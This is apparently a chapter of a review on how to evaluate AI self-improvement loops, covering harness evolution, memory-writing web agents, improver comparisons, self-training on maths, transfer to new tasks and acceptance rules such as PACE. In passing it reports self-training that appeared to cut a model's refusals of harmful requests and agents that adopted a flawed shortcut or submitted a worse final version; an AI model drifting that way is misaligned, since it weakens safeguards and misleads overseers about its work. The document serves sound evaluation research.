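A loop that attempts the same tasks in five rounds has five chances to solve each one. Some of its gain would come from those extra chances even if the model learned nothing between rounds.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, measured how much. "Harness" is another word for an agent's scaffold, and harness evolution means that a model reads the records of earlier attempts and rewrites the scaffold for all tasks. The tasks were the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. Wang and colleagues compared harness evolution with three other ways to use a budget of five rounds:

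- Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement lets each attempt build on the one before.
- Harness scaling rewrites the scaffold separately for each task.

They tested each method with and without access to the tasks' own tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Method | Model judges its own work | With test results | With test results, solved in any of five attempts |
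|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Harness evolution came last among the four methods in every column. The middle column slightly favors parallel sampling, which could keep any attempt that passed the tests, while harness evolution got only one attempt with its best scaffold. But harness evolution also came last when five attempts counted.

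The best argument for harness evolution is that developers only have to do it once. A better scaffold would help on every later task, whereas parallel sampling costs five times as much on each new task and needs a way to pick the right attempt. Wang and colleagues tested this too. They evolved a scaffold on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tried it on the remaining 34. The original and evolved scaffolds both averaged 63.2%. With only 34 tasks, each is worth about three points, so the test could have missed a modest gain, but it showed no sign of a large one.

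Harness scaling did much better on games. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of visual games whose rules the player has to discover, and its score rewards finishing in few moves. In one condition the agent kept trying with a strong fixed scaffold, and in the other it could also write itself notes, skills and tools during play. With 2,000 actions in both conditions, Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 with the fixed scaffold alone to 77.5 when it could add to it. It did better on 19 of the 25 games and worse on 4. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. On five long strategy and dungeon games from the EdgeBench benchmark, the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

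Wang and colleagues suggest that the games suit this method because they are unfamiliar, leave plenty of room to improve and give detailed feedback. On Terminal-Bench, a command line and a basic prompt are already enough for most solvable tasks. The agent adapted its scaffold to each game separately, so these results show that a loop can beat plain search on the problem it is working on, but not that it produced something reusable.

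"Equal compute" can mean several things. Giving the old and new versions the same resources per task tests whether the new version is a better product. To test whether the loop was a good way to find the new version, the loop and plain search should get the same total budget. Neither comparison accounts for everything that went into the new version, which includes failed candidates, judging and human repairs. Chen and colleagues advise authors to state which quantity they matched, since two loops that make the same number of proposals can use very different amounts of compute.

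The choice of baseline also matters. Tan and colleagues were unusually thorough in matching tokens, GPU-hours, time and several other quantities, but they did this only for baselines that were other ways of running their improvement loop. They didn't give the same budget to the unchanged model making repeated attempts, which was the strongest baseline on Terminal-Bench when the model judged its own work.

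### Rewarding the loop with the truth

A loop with a learned metric may fail because the metric is wrong or because the loop is bad at finding improvements. Running the loop again with true labels in place of the metric distinguishes these causes. If the loop then works, a better metric should help, but if it still fails, a better metric won't fix it.

The Terminal-Bench experiment included this control. Harness evolution lost 0.8 points when the model judged its own work and gained 2.1 when it had test results. Parallel sampling gained 14.4 points with the same test results, so the metric wasn't the main problem. For GPT-5.4 alone, however, harness evolution lowered the score by 5.6 points with self-judgement and raised it by 2.7 with test results, so for that model much of the damage came from the feedback.

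In Zhou's experiment with self-judging maths models, the judge clearly caused the false gain. But training on true labels raised accuracy by only 3 points, so even a perfect judge would not have produced a large real gain under the same training recipe.

This control requires the labels that a learned metric is supposed to replace. A developer can run it on a related task with an answer key, such as maths problems, but the result may not hold for essays or research plans.

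### Running the whole loop again

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports no reliable gain from self-improvement loops, even when they were given the true result of every task. The researchers tested two methods in which a web-browsing agent writes notes after each task and reads them before later tasks. Agent Workflow Memory stores procedures from successful attempts, while ReasoningBank stores lessons from successes and failures. They ran each method, and an agent without notes, three times on each of three benchmarks with GPT-5-mini.

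The original papers reported gains on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, of 3.6 points for Agent Workflow Memory and 7.2 points for ReasoningBank, which was tested on 684 of the tasks. With the newer model, Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.7 points below the agent without notes, and ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points above it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Even without notes, the new agent did slightly better than the older one had with ReasoningBank. A loop that helps a weak agent may therefore improve a stronger one very little.

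The loops also made results less predictable. On the 180 WebArena tasks that use the software site GitLab, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart for the plain agent and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. The standard deviation between runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 2. Three runs give only a rough standard deviation, but there is good reason to expect an increase, because each note affects what happens later.

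In one example, a map website failed to load, and the agent estimated a distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the Earth's surface. This occasionally produced the right answer, so the agent recorded it as a useful strategy. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the formula instead of the site's route planner.

The biggest problem was task order, which repeating the same run three times would not have revealed. WebArena's default order starts with easier tasks, which works as a hidden curriculum. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank went from 1.5 points above the plain agent to 4.5 points below it. Giving the model clearer information when it wrote its notes recovered only 31% of the lost performance. Ye and colleagues recommend reporting several runs and random task orders.

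How many runs a study needs depends on how much they vary. With *k* runs whose gains have a standard deviation of *s*, the 95% interval for the average gain is approximately

average gain ± t × s / √k

where *t* is about 4.3 for three runs, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. If *s* is 2 points, three runs give an interval of ± 5.0 points, five give ± 2.5 and ten give ± 1.4. Scoring one final system many times doesn't help, because it measures only the noise in the evaluation.

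Few developers can run an expensive loop ten times. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-day run of AIDE², a loop in which one agent rewrites the code of a second agent that does machine-learning research. The loop tested 99 proposals and accepted seven. Two complete reruns accepted two and four. All three runs raised the loop's own score, but luck alone could account for about four accepted changes, so the counts are weak evidence that the reruns worked. Four benchmarks that played no part in selection confirmed the main run's gain, but Srikanth and colleagues did not test agents from the reruns on them.

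### Has the improver got better?

A loop's history shows each improver working only on the system that existed at the time. If later rounds bring larger gains, either the improver got better or the system became easier to improve.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B, perhaps because B needs only one small repair to work. If the loop applies its earlier improver to A and its later one to B, the gain per round rises from 0.1 to 0.8 even though the two improvers are equally good.

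A different explanation would produce exactly the same history:

| Explanation | Earlier improver on A | Later improver on A | Earlier improver on B | Later improver on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is easier to improve | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The later improver is better | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The loop produces only the numbers in the first and last columns, and these are the same in both rows. Chen and colleagues prove that more runs of the same kind can't settle the question if the system's state completely determines which improver works on it. Choosing two systems with equal scores doesn't help either, since A and B both score zero. The opposite mistake is also possible, because gains often shrink as a system approaches its best possible score, even if the improver is getting better.

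The two missing columns come from a same-start test. The developer makes two copies of one system, applies the earlier improver to one and the later improver to the other, and audits the results. Everything except the improver, including the budget, has to be identical. The result applies to that starting system, so a broader claim requires repeating the test with several different starting systems.

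Tan and colleagues ran this test on two copies of the system produced by one full term of improvement. The original improver added 4.9 points to one copy, and an updated improver added 7.2 to the other. The updated improver was ahead on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. However, the update drew on the record of how the loop had built that same system, so starting from an unrelated system would better test whether the improver had learned something general.

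Srikanth and colleagues compared an agent that AIDE² had discovered with the human-designed agent that had driven its discovery, but the result was inconclusive. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps to improve the same starting agent. The final scores averaged 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The discovered agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-designed one, but three runs each were too few to show that it was faster. The scores also came from the tasks the loop used for selection. The test took three times as many steps as the eight-day run, and the researchers considered further runs and a full audit of each too expensive.

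The answer can also depend on which model is used. Chen and colleagues note that STOP, an early program that improves its own code for improving other programs, produced a better improver with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

Many studies run one loop with an improver that can change and another with a frozen improver. Comparing the two is a good test of whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a whole run. It doesn't show that a later improver beats an earlier one, because the improvers in the two loops are soon working on different systems.

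The same difficulty affects claims that gains compound. Tan and colleagues continued both versions for five terms. The total gain was 26.2 points with updates to the improver and 20.7 without, and the gap widened every term. But the advantage per term fell from 2.3 points in the second term to 0.7 in the fifth, so the widening gap isn't evidence that the improver's advantage keeps growing. The advantage may not have shrunk either, because after the second term the two improvers no longer started from the same system. Repeating the same-start test at each term would show how the advantage changed.

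### How often researchers make these comparisons

Chen and colleagues searched a preprint archive for papers up to October 17, 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement, or a close variant, in the title or abstract, and found 173. They removed surveys, proposals and other papers that didn't run and evaluate their own improvement loop. Of the 114 studies left, 90 call their loop recursive self-improvement.

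Chen and colleagues coded 30 features of each study from its full text, using a language-model assistant to propose the first set of codes. A person who hadn't seen these codes then coded a random sample of 30 studies. The two sets differed in 177 places, and a third reader, who didn't know which codes came from whom, sided with the person in 174 of them. Chen and colleagues clarified the rules and recoded the other studies, but no person checked most of those codes individually. They later excluded one study from the random sample, leaving 29.

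| What the study reports | The 90 studies | Human-coded sample of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used for development | 90% | 83% |
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% |
| Audit scores across rounds or checkpoints | 43% | 45% |
| A comparison at a matched budget | 37% | 34% |
| At least two audited runs of the full loop | 22% | 14% |
| A loop with shuffled or useless feedback, or a similar control | 19% | 28% |

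The sample includes seven studies that don't call their own loop recursive self-improvement. Among the other 22, 45% used tasks untouched by selection and 14% audited two or more runs. The assistant's codes therefore probably made evaluation of the final system look more independent than it was. With so few studies, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval for audited reruns in the full sample runs from 5% to 31%. Controls counted as missing may have been run but not reported.

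Few studies combine the controls. Only 6 of the 90 report audit scores across rounds, audited reruns and a matched-budget comparison.

The gap is widest for claims about the improver. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22 of these. But only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same start with a matched budget. A second coder independently checked these comparisons, and Chen and colleagues adopted that coder's judgements, with a stricter rule for what counts as the same start.

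| Comparison reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Same start, matched budget | 4 |
| Same start, budget not clearly matched | 3 |
| Changing improver against a frozen one | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as a frozen judge | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Chen and colleagues found similar gaps when they applied the same rules to 20 well-known self-improvement studies, only two of which were in their search results. Nearly all the studies evaluated the final system on tasks beyond those used in development, but only a quarter audited repeated runs and a fifth matched the budget. Eight claimed a better improver, but only STOP compared improvers from the same starting point.

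## Is the gain retained on new tasks, old tasks and later rounds?

A model's average score can rise while it loses the ability to solve many individual problems. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on its own correct answers and raised its accuracy on 1,163 maths problems by 5.6 percentage points. But the trained model usually failed 106 problems it had usually solved before. Gains can also fail to carry over to tasks unlike those used in the loop, or shrink as the loop continues.

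### Measures of retention

| Measure | Formula | When it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retained share | audited gain ÷ reported gain | Both gains are on the same scale, and the reported gain is well above its noise |
| Recovered share | true gain from a loop rewarded by the learned metric ÷ true gain from the same loop rewarded by true labels | Both loops have the same start, budget and audit, and the gains are averages over several runs |
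| Forgetting rate | problems solved before but failed now ÷ problems solved before | The model solved many of the problems at the start, and each problem gets many samples |
| Loss ratio | problems lost ÷ problems gained | Comparisons stay on one set of problems, and the model gained at least a few |
| Success within k samples | average over problems of 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the chance that one sample is correct | Both versions get the same k, and lucky guesses are rare |
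| Score per round | audit score of each version the loop kept | Every round uses the same audit tasks and grader |

In Hu and Tang's tests of GEPA on TREC, the retained share was 19.2 ÷ 38.8 = 49% with 16 validation questions and 18.9 ÷ 15.9 = 119% with 256. A value above 100% means the loop's own score understated the gain. If the reported gain is close to zero, the ratio can take almost any value, so it is better to give the two gains separately.

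A loop can have a retained share of 100% even if its gain was very small. The recovered share measures how much of the achievable gain came from training on the learned metric. Ye and Benton used this measure to compare training on cheap proxies with training directly on expert scores.

To estimate success within k samples, draw n samples per problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The chance that k samples picked from those n include a correct one is

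1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This measure is useless for most multiple-choice tests. With four options, random guessing finds the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time.

### The changes an untrained model seems to show

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for three rounds, each on 256 new problems. One method, STaR, trained the model on its own answers that matched the answer key. Another trained it on its own answers that agreed with the majority of eight attempts. The third, distillation, used correct answers written by a much stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. A frozen copy of Qwen3-8B was the control.

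Many studies label a problem as solved or unsolved from a single "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next word. These labels can change between runs, although greedy answers should in principle be identical. When Xu and colleagues evaluated the frozen copy twice on 200 problems from MATH-500, a standard maths test, it seemed to lose 9 problems and gain 6, a loss ratio of 1.5 without any training between the evaluations.

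Most of these changes occurred because servers process requests in batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic and can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4 out of 200. The model solved one of the nine "lost" problems in 89.8% of samples both times. On one of the "gained" problems, its success rate had fallen from 13% to 2%.

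Xu and colleagues therefore drew 128 samples per problem and used the share of correct ones, the solve rate. A problem becomes solved when its solve rate reaches 0.59 and unsolved when it drops below 0.41. In between, it keeps its previous label. The limits are two standard errors either side of one half:

1/2 ± 2 × √(1 / (4 × 128))

Under this rule, the frozen copy gained none of the 200 problems and lost one.

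Sampling doesn't solve the problem for claims that a model has gained a new ability. A common test counts the problems that the original model never solved in k samples and the trained model solves at least once. The researchers applied it to 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The untrained model failed 25 of these problems in all 128 samples. When it was evaluated again, still without training, it solved 7 of the 25, which the test would count as a 28% success rate.

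In all seven cases, only one sample was correct. If a model has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and then a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128 attempts. Such a problem will often look newly solved even though the model has not improved.

Requiring two correct samples removed all seven, but it did not reliably fix this. Xu and colleagues had eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which give 110 ordered before-and-after pairs. Across those pairs, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of unreached problems as newly solved, compared with 4.8% for a model trained on majority votes.

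The repeated evaluations required no extra compute, because every training run began by evaluating the same untrained model. Four evaluations would not have been enough, since estimates of the 5.8% figure from four ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%. It took nine to get reliably within two percentage points.

### A test for each problem

The recommended alternative drops the threshold and works as follows:

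1. Evaluate the untrained model several times and pool the samples. With eleven evaluations of 128 samples, each problem has 1,408.
2. Sample the trained model 128 times on each problem.
3. For each problem, calculate the probability *p* of the trained model getting at least this many correct answers if its success rate had not changed. This is Fisher's exact test. It takes the total number of correct answers as fixed and computes how often chance would put so many of them among the trained model's samples.
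4. Rank the problems from the smallest *p* to the largest. Find the last rank *i* at which *p* is at most 0.05 × *i* ÷ (number of problems), and count every problem up to that rank as improved. This keeps the expected share of false detections to about 5%.

Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem in 1,408 samples. One correct answer in 128 samples from the trained model is weak evidence (*p* = 128/1,536 = 0.083), while two correct answers give *p* = 0.007.

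Whether *p* = 0.007 is small enough to count as an improvement depends on the results for the other problems. With 60 problems, it is small enough only if at least nine count as improved, so a method that improves many problems has a looser threshold for each one. Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter rule that removes this advantage, and their main comparison held. They also ran the test using each evaluation of the untrained model in turn in place of the trained model's, and none of the 660 tests detected an improvement.

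### What the training gained and lost

The untrained model rarely solved 22 of the 60 AIME problems, succeeding on each in at most five of 1,408 samples. Distillation improved performance on far more of these 22 problems than self-training did.

| Training | Runs | Change in accuracy on all 60 (points) | Improved, of the 22 rarely solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers that match the key | 1 | +1.8 | 2 |
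| Own answers that match the majority | 3 | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Majority vote as a reinforcement-learning reward | 1 | +1.6 | 1 |
| Distillation from a stronger model | 3 | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
| None (frozen control) | 11 evaluations | – | 0 |

The table shows one of three reinforcement-learning runs. All three ended in endless repetition, much like the majority-vote collapse described earlier.

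Distillation improved more of the rarely solved problems, and its larger overall gain doesn't fully explain this. Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for each method's overall gain, and found that distillation raised the odds of solving these problems by about 6.8 times as much as training on the model's own correct answers did.

To measure losses, they needed problems that the model might no longer solve after training. They tested the untrained model on 10,999 maths problems and kept 1,163 that it solved about half the time. By the solve-rate rule, the untrained model solved 711 of these.

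| Training | Problems gained | Problems lost | Forgetting rate | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers that match the key | 149 | 106 | 15% | 0.71 |
| Own answers that match the majority | 145 | 88 | 12% | 0.61 |
| None (frozen control, median) | 10 | 8 | 1% | – |

Both methods lost 11 to 13 times as many problems as the frozen control. Across 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, no problem's solve rate changed by more than 23.4 points. The solve rate fell by more than that on 58 of the 106 problems lost by one method and 60 of the 88 lost by the other.

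Answers cut off at the length limit make it hard to tell how much distillation harmed the model. The trained model had picked up its teacher's wordy style, and the share of cut-off answers rose from 16.5% to as much as 65.3%. It appeared to lose 177 problems, which would make distillation the most destructive method, but its accuracy among finished answers rose from 66% to 85%. That comparison isn't clean either, because finished answers may come from easier problems. Xu and colleagues left the 177 out of their conclusions. Recording how many answers reach the length limit would make such losses easier to interpret.

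The forgetting rate of 12% to 15% applies only to problems chosen for being borderline. On the 200 ordinary MATH-500 problems, the two kinds of self-training lost one and two problems, and the frozen control lost one. The untrained model solved only 8 AIME problems, so losing one would give a forgetting rate of 12.5%. Xu and colleagues had predicted that majority-vote training would do more damage where the votes were less accurate. When they trained on the AIME problems, at least 70% of the majority answers were wrong, but the model lost no problems because it had solved so few to begin with.

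Results for majority-vote training varied widely between runs. On 175 of the problems, its loss ratio was 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33 in three runs, while STaR's was 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45. Based on the first run alone, majority-vote training would have looked less harmful than STaR. The recovered share was just as unstable. In the first run, accuracy rose by 4.0 points with majority votes and 5.6 with true answers, a recovered share of 71%. Averaged over all three runs, the gains were about 0.1 and 6.0 points, a recovered share of 1%.

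Counting gained and lost problems also takes far more data than comparing averages, because only borderline problems change. Xu and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 249 changed problems per method to detect the difference they saw between the two kinds of self-training, but a pilot with 112 problems produced 24 changed problems.

Training can weaken abilities that the loop never tests, such as refusing harmful requests. In a probe with only 10 prompts, self-training appeared to cut refusals by 10 points. In a larger probe, three readings of the fall were 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, so Xu and colleagues could conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points.

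### New ability or more dependable ability?

Researchers disagree about whether training a model on its own answers can give it new abilities or only makes it more likely to give right answers that it could already give occasionally. The second possibility is the sharpening described earlier for majority votes.

An invented set of 100 problems shows how to tell the two apart. Before training, a model solves 50 of them half the time, 30 of them 5% of the time and the other 20 never. Training raises the success rate on the first group to 90% but lowers it on the second to 0.5%. Average success on a single attempt rises from 26.5% to 45.2%, but the expected share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts falls from 79.8% to 61.8%. That fall matters for a loop because later rounds learn from whatever correct answers the model produces.

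According to Xu and colleagues, this kind of crossover has occurred in real models. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers do worse than their base models when both get many attempts. Wu and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that such training can't produce solutions the base model would never produce, but Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that prolonged training does extend what a model can solve.

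The *Phantom Gains* results mostly support sharpening. On AIME and MATH-500, the untrained model's samples already included at least one correct solution to every problem that the self-trained models newly solved on a typical attempt, though there were only nine. Distillation used the same training recipe on a similar amount of data and raised the success rate on rarely solved problems, so the recipe wasn't what limited self-training.

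There is much less evidence on problems that the model had never solved. Distillation improved five of the ten in at least one run, and self-training improved two. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). Self-training's two successes count slightly against the strongest form of the sharpening view.

The disagreement is partly about the word "never". Zero successes in 1,408 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.2%, and no amount of sampling can show that the rate is exactly zero. A study that claims new ability should therefore state how many attempts it gave the original model. If a loop finds a one-in-a-thousand solution, trains on it and makes it reliable, it has strictly speaking only sharpened the model, but most users would call the result a new ability. Repeating this over many rounds might improve a model a great deal. Xu and colleagues tested only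 three rounds, about 270 training steps, on one family of models. Their results are good evidence that short self-training mostly makes existing ability more dependable, but they don't settle whether long training can do more.

### Do gains carry over to other tasks?

A gain can be real on the loop's own tasks but absent on others, as with the driving policies that did worse in an unfamiliar city. Two similar loops in which coding agents rewrite their own code had very different results on new tasks.

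Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the loop in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, which keeps an archive of agents and the records of their attempts. Earlier systems, including HGM, edit an agent after looking at one failure. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare one agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Liu and colleagues ran both systems on 60 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, with the same starting agent and the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. They then froze the resulting agents and tested them on two other benchmarks.

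| Benchmark | Starting agent | HGM | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, used for evolution | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, held out | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, held out | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

HGM gained 27.1 points on its own tasks and almost nothing elsewhere. The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42.4 points on its own tasks, and 10.0 and 13.3 points on the held-out benchmarks. The held-out benchmarks involve finding and fixing faults in large codebases, so a point on them is not the same as a point on short exercises. The ratios of held-out gain to own-task gain, 24% and 31%, are therefore not valid measures of how much of the gain was retained.

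The percentages are consistent with held-out sets of 60 tasks each. If the sets are that size, the gains are 6 and 8 tasks, and HGM's apparent loss on SWE-bench Pro is only 2 tasks. If answers vary as much as in Hu and Tang's audits, the interval on each gain is about ±10 points, so each gain is barely distinguishable from noise. Pooled across both sets, the gain is 11.7 ± 7.4 points. This is fairly convincing evidence that this agent improved, but weaker evidence about the method, because Liu and colleagues ran few independent evolutions.

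Gains can also carry over to a different model. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues evolved a scaffold with a Qwen model on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which raised its score by 10.0 points. The same scaffold raised the scores of two DeepSeek models by 16.7 and 30.0 points on the same tasks. This shows that the scaffold wasn't fitted to one model, but it may have been fitted to those tasks.

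A high score on the loop's own tasks is a poor guide to which changes will transfer. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment with RRSI, a system that uses extra rules to stop an agent's scaffold from overfitting. Without those rules, the loop scored 92.8 on its own tasks, the highest of any version tested, but averaged only 40.3 on unfamiliar tasks, within a point of the unevolved scaffold.

### What happens in later rounds

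Of the 45 studies in Chen and colleagues' survey that claim gains build up over time, 27 report audited scores across rounds or checkpoints.

*ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually complete records for a loop that trains a model to read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In each round, the loop finds the model's weaknesses on 3,000 feedback questions, creates 10,000 new training questions aimed at those weaknesses and retrains the model. The external score is the average across seven benchmarks that the loop doesn't use.

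| Round | Errors on feedback questions | Fall in errors (points) | External score | External gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 39.6% | – | 30.15 | – |
| 1 | 32.8% | 6.9 | 43.22 | 13.07 |
| 2 | 26.8% | 6.0 | 46.23 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 21.3% | 5.4 | 46.61 | 0.38 |

The feedback score improved almost as much in the third round as in the first, while the external gain nearly vanished. Dividing the external gain by the fall in feedback errors gives 1.9, 0.5 and 0.07 for the three rounds. These ratios aren't the share of the gain retained, because the two scores use different tasks and units, but their steep decline shows that correcting errors on the feedback questions helped less and less on other tasks.

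The last gain of 0.38 points is also smaller than the standard deviation of 1.40 that Wang and colleagues report for the first-round score, so the third round may have added nothing. Four of the seven benchmark scores fell in that round, one of them by only 0.15 points. But scores on two further test sets rose by 1.4 and 4.0 points, so the model was still improving on some tests.

Another round can also undo earlier gains. In *DataFoundry* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent repeatedly revises a program that turns textbooks and other documents into training data for a smaller model. The results were best after two rounds. On finance questions, the smaller model scored 57.8 when trained on general instructions alone and 66.1 with the data from the second version of the program. Chen and colleagues report that one more round lowered the score to 58.3, leaving only 0.5 of the 8.3-point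 gain. The loop's own signal gave some warning of this, because the agent's assessments of small trial batches usually began to get worse after two rounds. Yang and colleagues had noticed this pattern and therefore fixed the number of rounds at two.

The best round is often hard to identify. *Recursa* (2026) reports training and test scores for every round of a system that improves reusable components for a language model. A task counts as fully passed only if the answer meets every criterion in the task's rubric.

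| Round | Training tasks fully passed | Test tasks fully passed | Test criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0% | 30.0% | 79.9% |
| 1 | 50.7% | 46.0% | 81.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 54.0% | 83.9% |
| 3 | 45.3% | 42.0% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 48.0% | 49.0% | 85.8% |
| 5 | 50.7% | 46.0% | 83.7% |

The data show a clear gain over the start, nearly all of it in the first two rounds, but not which later version was best. The share of test tasks fully passed peaks in round 2 and ends 8 points lower. This drop is weak evidence of decay, because with only 100 test tasks each of those scores has a standard error of about 5 points. The other measures peak at different times: the share of individual criteria met is highest in round 4, and the training score is highest in rounds 1 and 5.

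*RSI-Forge* (2026) gave four models three sessions each on 120 research tasks. The three stronger models also made most of their gains in the first session. At least one model made further progress in later sessions on 84% of the tasks, but some agents submitted a final version that scored lower than one they had saved earlier.

Rounds of self-improvement can destroy old abilities even when the score has no noise or bias. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for a loop that scores a program by how many tasks it solves within a time limit, when the developers care about all the tasks it can eventually solve. Suppose a program can solve 20 tasks, all too slowly to count. Each round makes one task fast enough and breaks another of the slow ones. After 10 rounds, the score has risen from 0 to 10, but the program can solve only 10 of the original 20 tasks. The paper recommends keeping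 a fixed time limit for routine rounds and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one.

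## When should a loop keep a new version, roll it back or stop?

At the end of each round, a loop either keeps the new version or rolls back, discarding it and continuing from the old one. Keeping a worse version lowers quality now and often in later rounds, which build on it. The loop can also mistakenly discard a better version, which wastes the round and any improvements that later rounds could have built on it.

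With a fixed amount of evidence, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A loop that rejects every change never keeps a worse version, and a loop that accepts every change never misses a better one. Hu and Tang derive the rule that gives the largest expected gain in a single round. In its simplest form, the loop accepts the best candidate if its measured gain is greater than

threshold = −μ × e² / s²

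where μ is the average true effect of a proposal, s is the standard deviation of the true effects, and e is the typical error in a measured gain. In their pilot runs of the smaller model on TREC, rewrites after the first changed accuracy by −9.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1. With 16 selection questions, e might be 8 points, and the threshold would be about 12 points. With 256 questions, e would be about 2 points and the threshold only 0.7. If proposals neither help nor harm on average, the threshold is zero.

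### Greedy acceptance

Most loops set the threshold at zero regardless of the proposals, so they keep any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. This is called greedy acceptance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares it to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and believing whichever results look good.

To measure the damage, ZayxShawn had small Qwen2.5 models run loops that rewrote their own prompts, using 40 questions to select changes and 120 to audit them. In one set of runs, the prompts had almost no room for improvement, and the models' answers varied randomly between attempts. The greedy loops still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no improvement on the audit. Many of these changes were harmless, since the largest model lost no accuracy over the run, though the smallest lost 4.9 points. The size of the losses is uncertain because each model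 had only three runs. Hu and Tang didn't see a clear loss of this kind in their preregistered study.

### A bet on the tasks where two versions disagree

PACE replaces greedy acceptance with a test that stays valid however often the loop checks the result. It treats each comparison as a series of bets that the candidate is better:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same task. If both are right or both are wrong, skip it.
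3. If only the candidate is right, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

Eight wins in a row take the wealth to 25.6, enough for acceptance. With one loss along the way, the candidate needs ten wins.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the average wealth never rises above 1. The chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%, because otherwise a gambler who always stopped at 20 would average more than 1. This limit holds even if the loop checks the wealth after every task and accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee when used this way.

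In a second set of runs, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so each run had one large improvement to find. PACE accepted only that improvement. Greedy loops accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points with little variation between runs, while greedy acceptance gained 54 with a standard deviation of 30. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE because the improvement was large enough to detect easily.

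Small improvements are harder for PACE. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, worth about 18 points, greedy loops recovered all 18 and PACE recovered 14. Part of the problem is the fixed bet of half the wealth. At that size, wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements:

ln 2 / (ln 1.5 + ln 2) ≈ 0.63

If two versions disagree on 10% of tasks and the candidate is 2 points better, it wins 60% of the disagreements. Its wealth will tend to shrink, and adding more tasks won't help. Betting one fifth of the wealth would work much better for this candidate, but the wealth would still take about 150 disagreements, or 1,500 tasks, to reach 20.

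PACE's guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time. A loop that tests 100 useless candidates could accept up to five on average. The proof assumes that the tasks played no part in producing the candidate, which isn't true when a loop reuses its selection set. Hu and Tang add that choosing the best of several candidates before testing also breaks the guarantee.

### One error budget for the whole run

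*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method that limits the error of an entire run, even if every round uses the same evaluation set. With REUSE, one can be 95% confident that every version the loop keeps is a real improvement on the one before.

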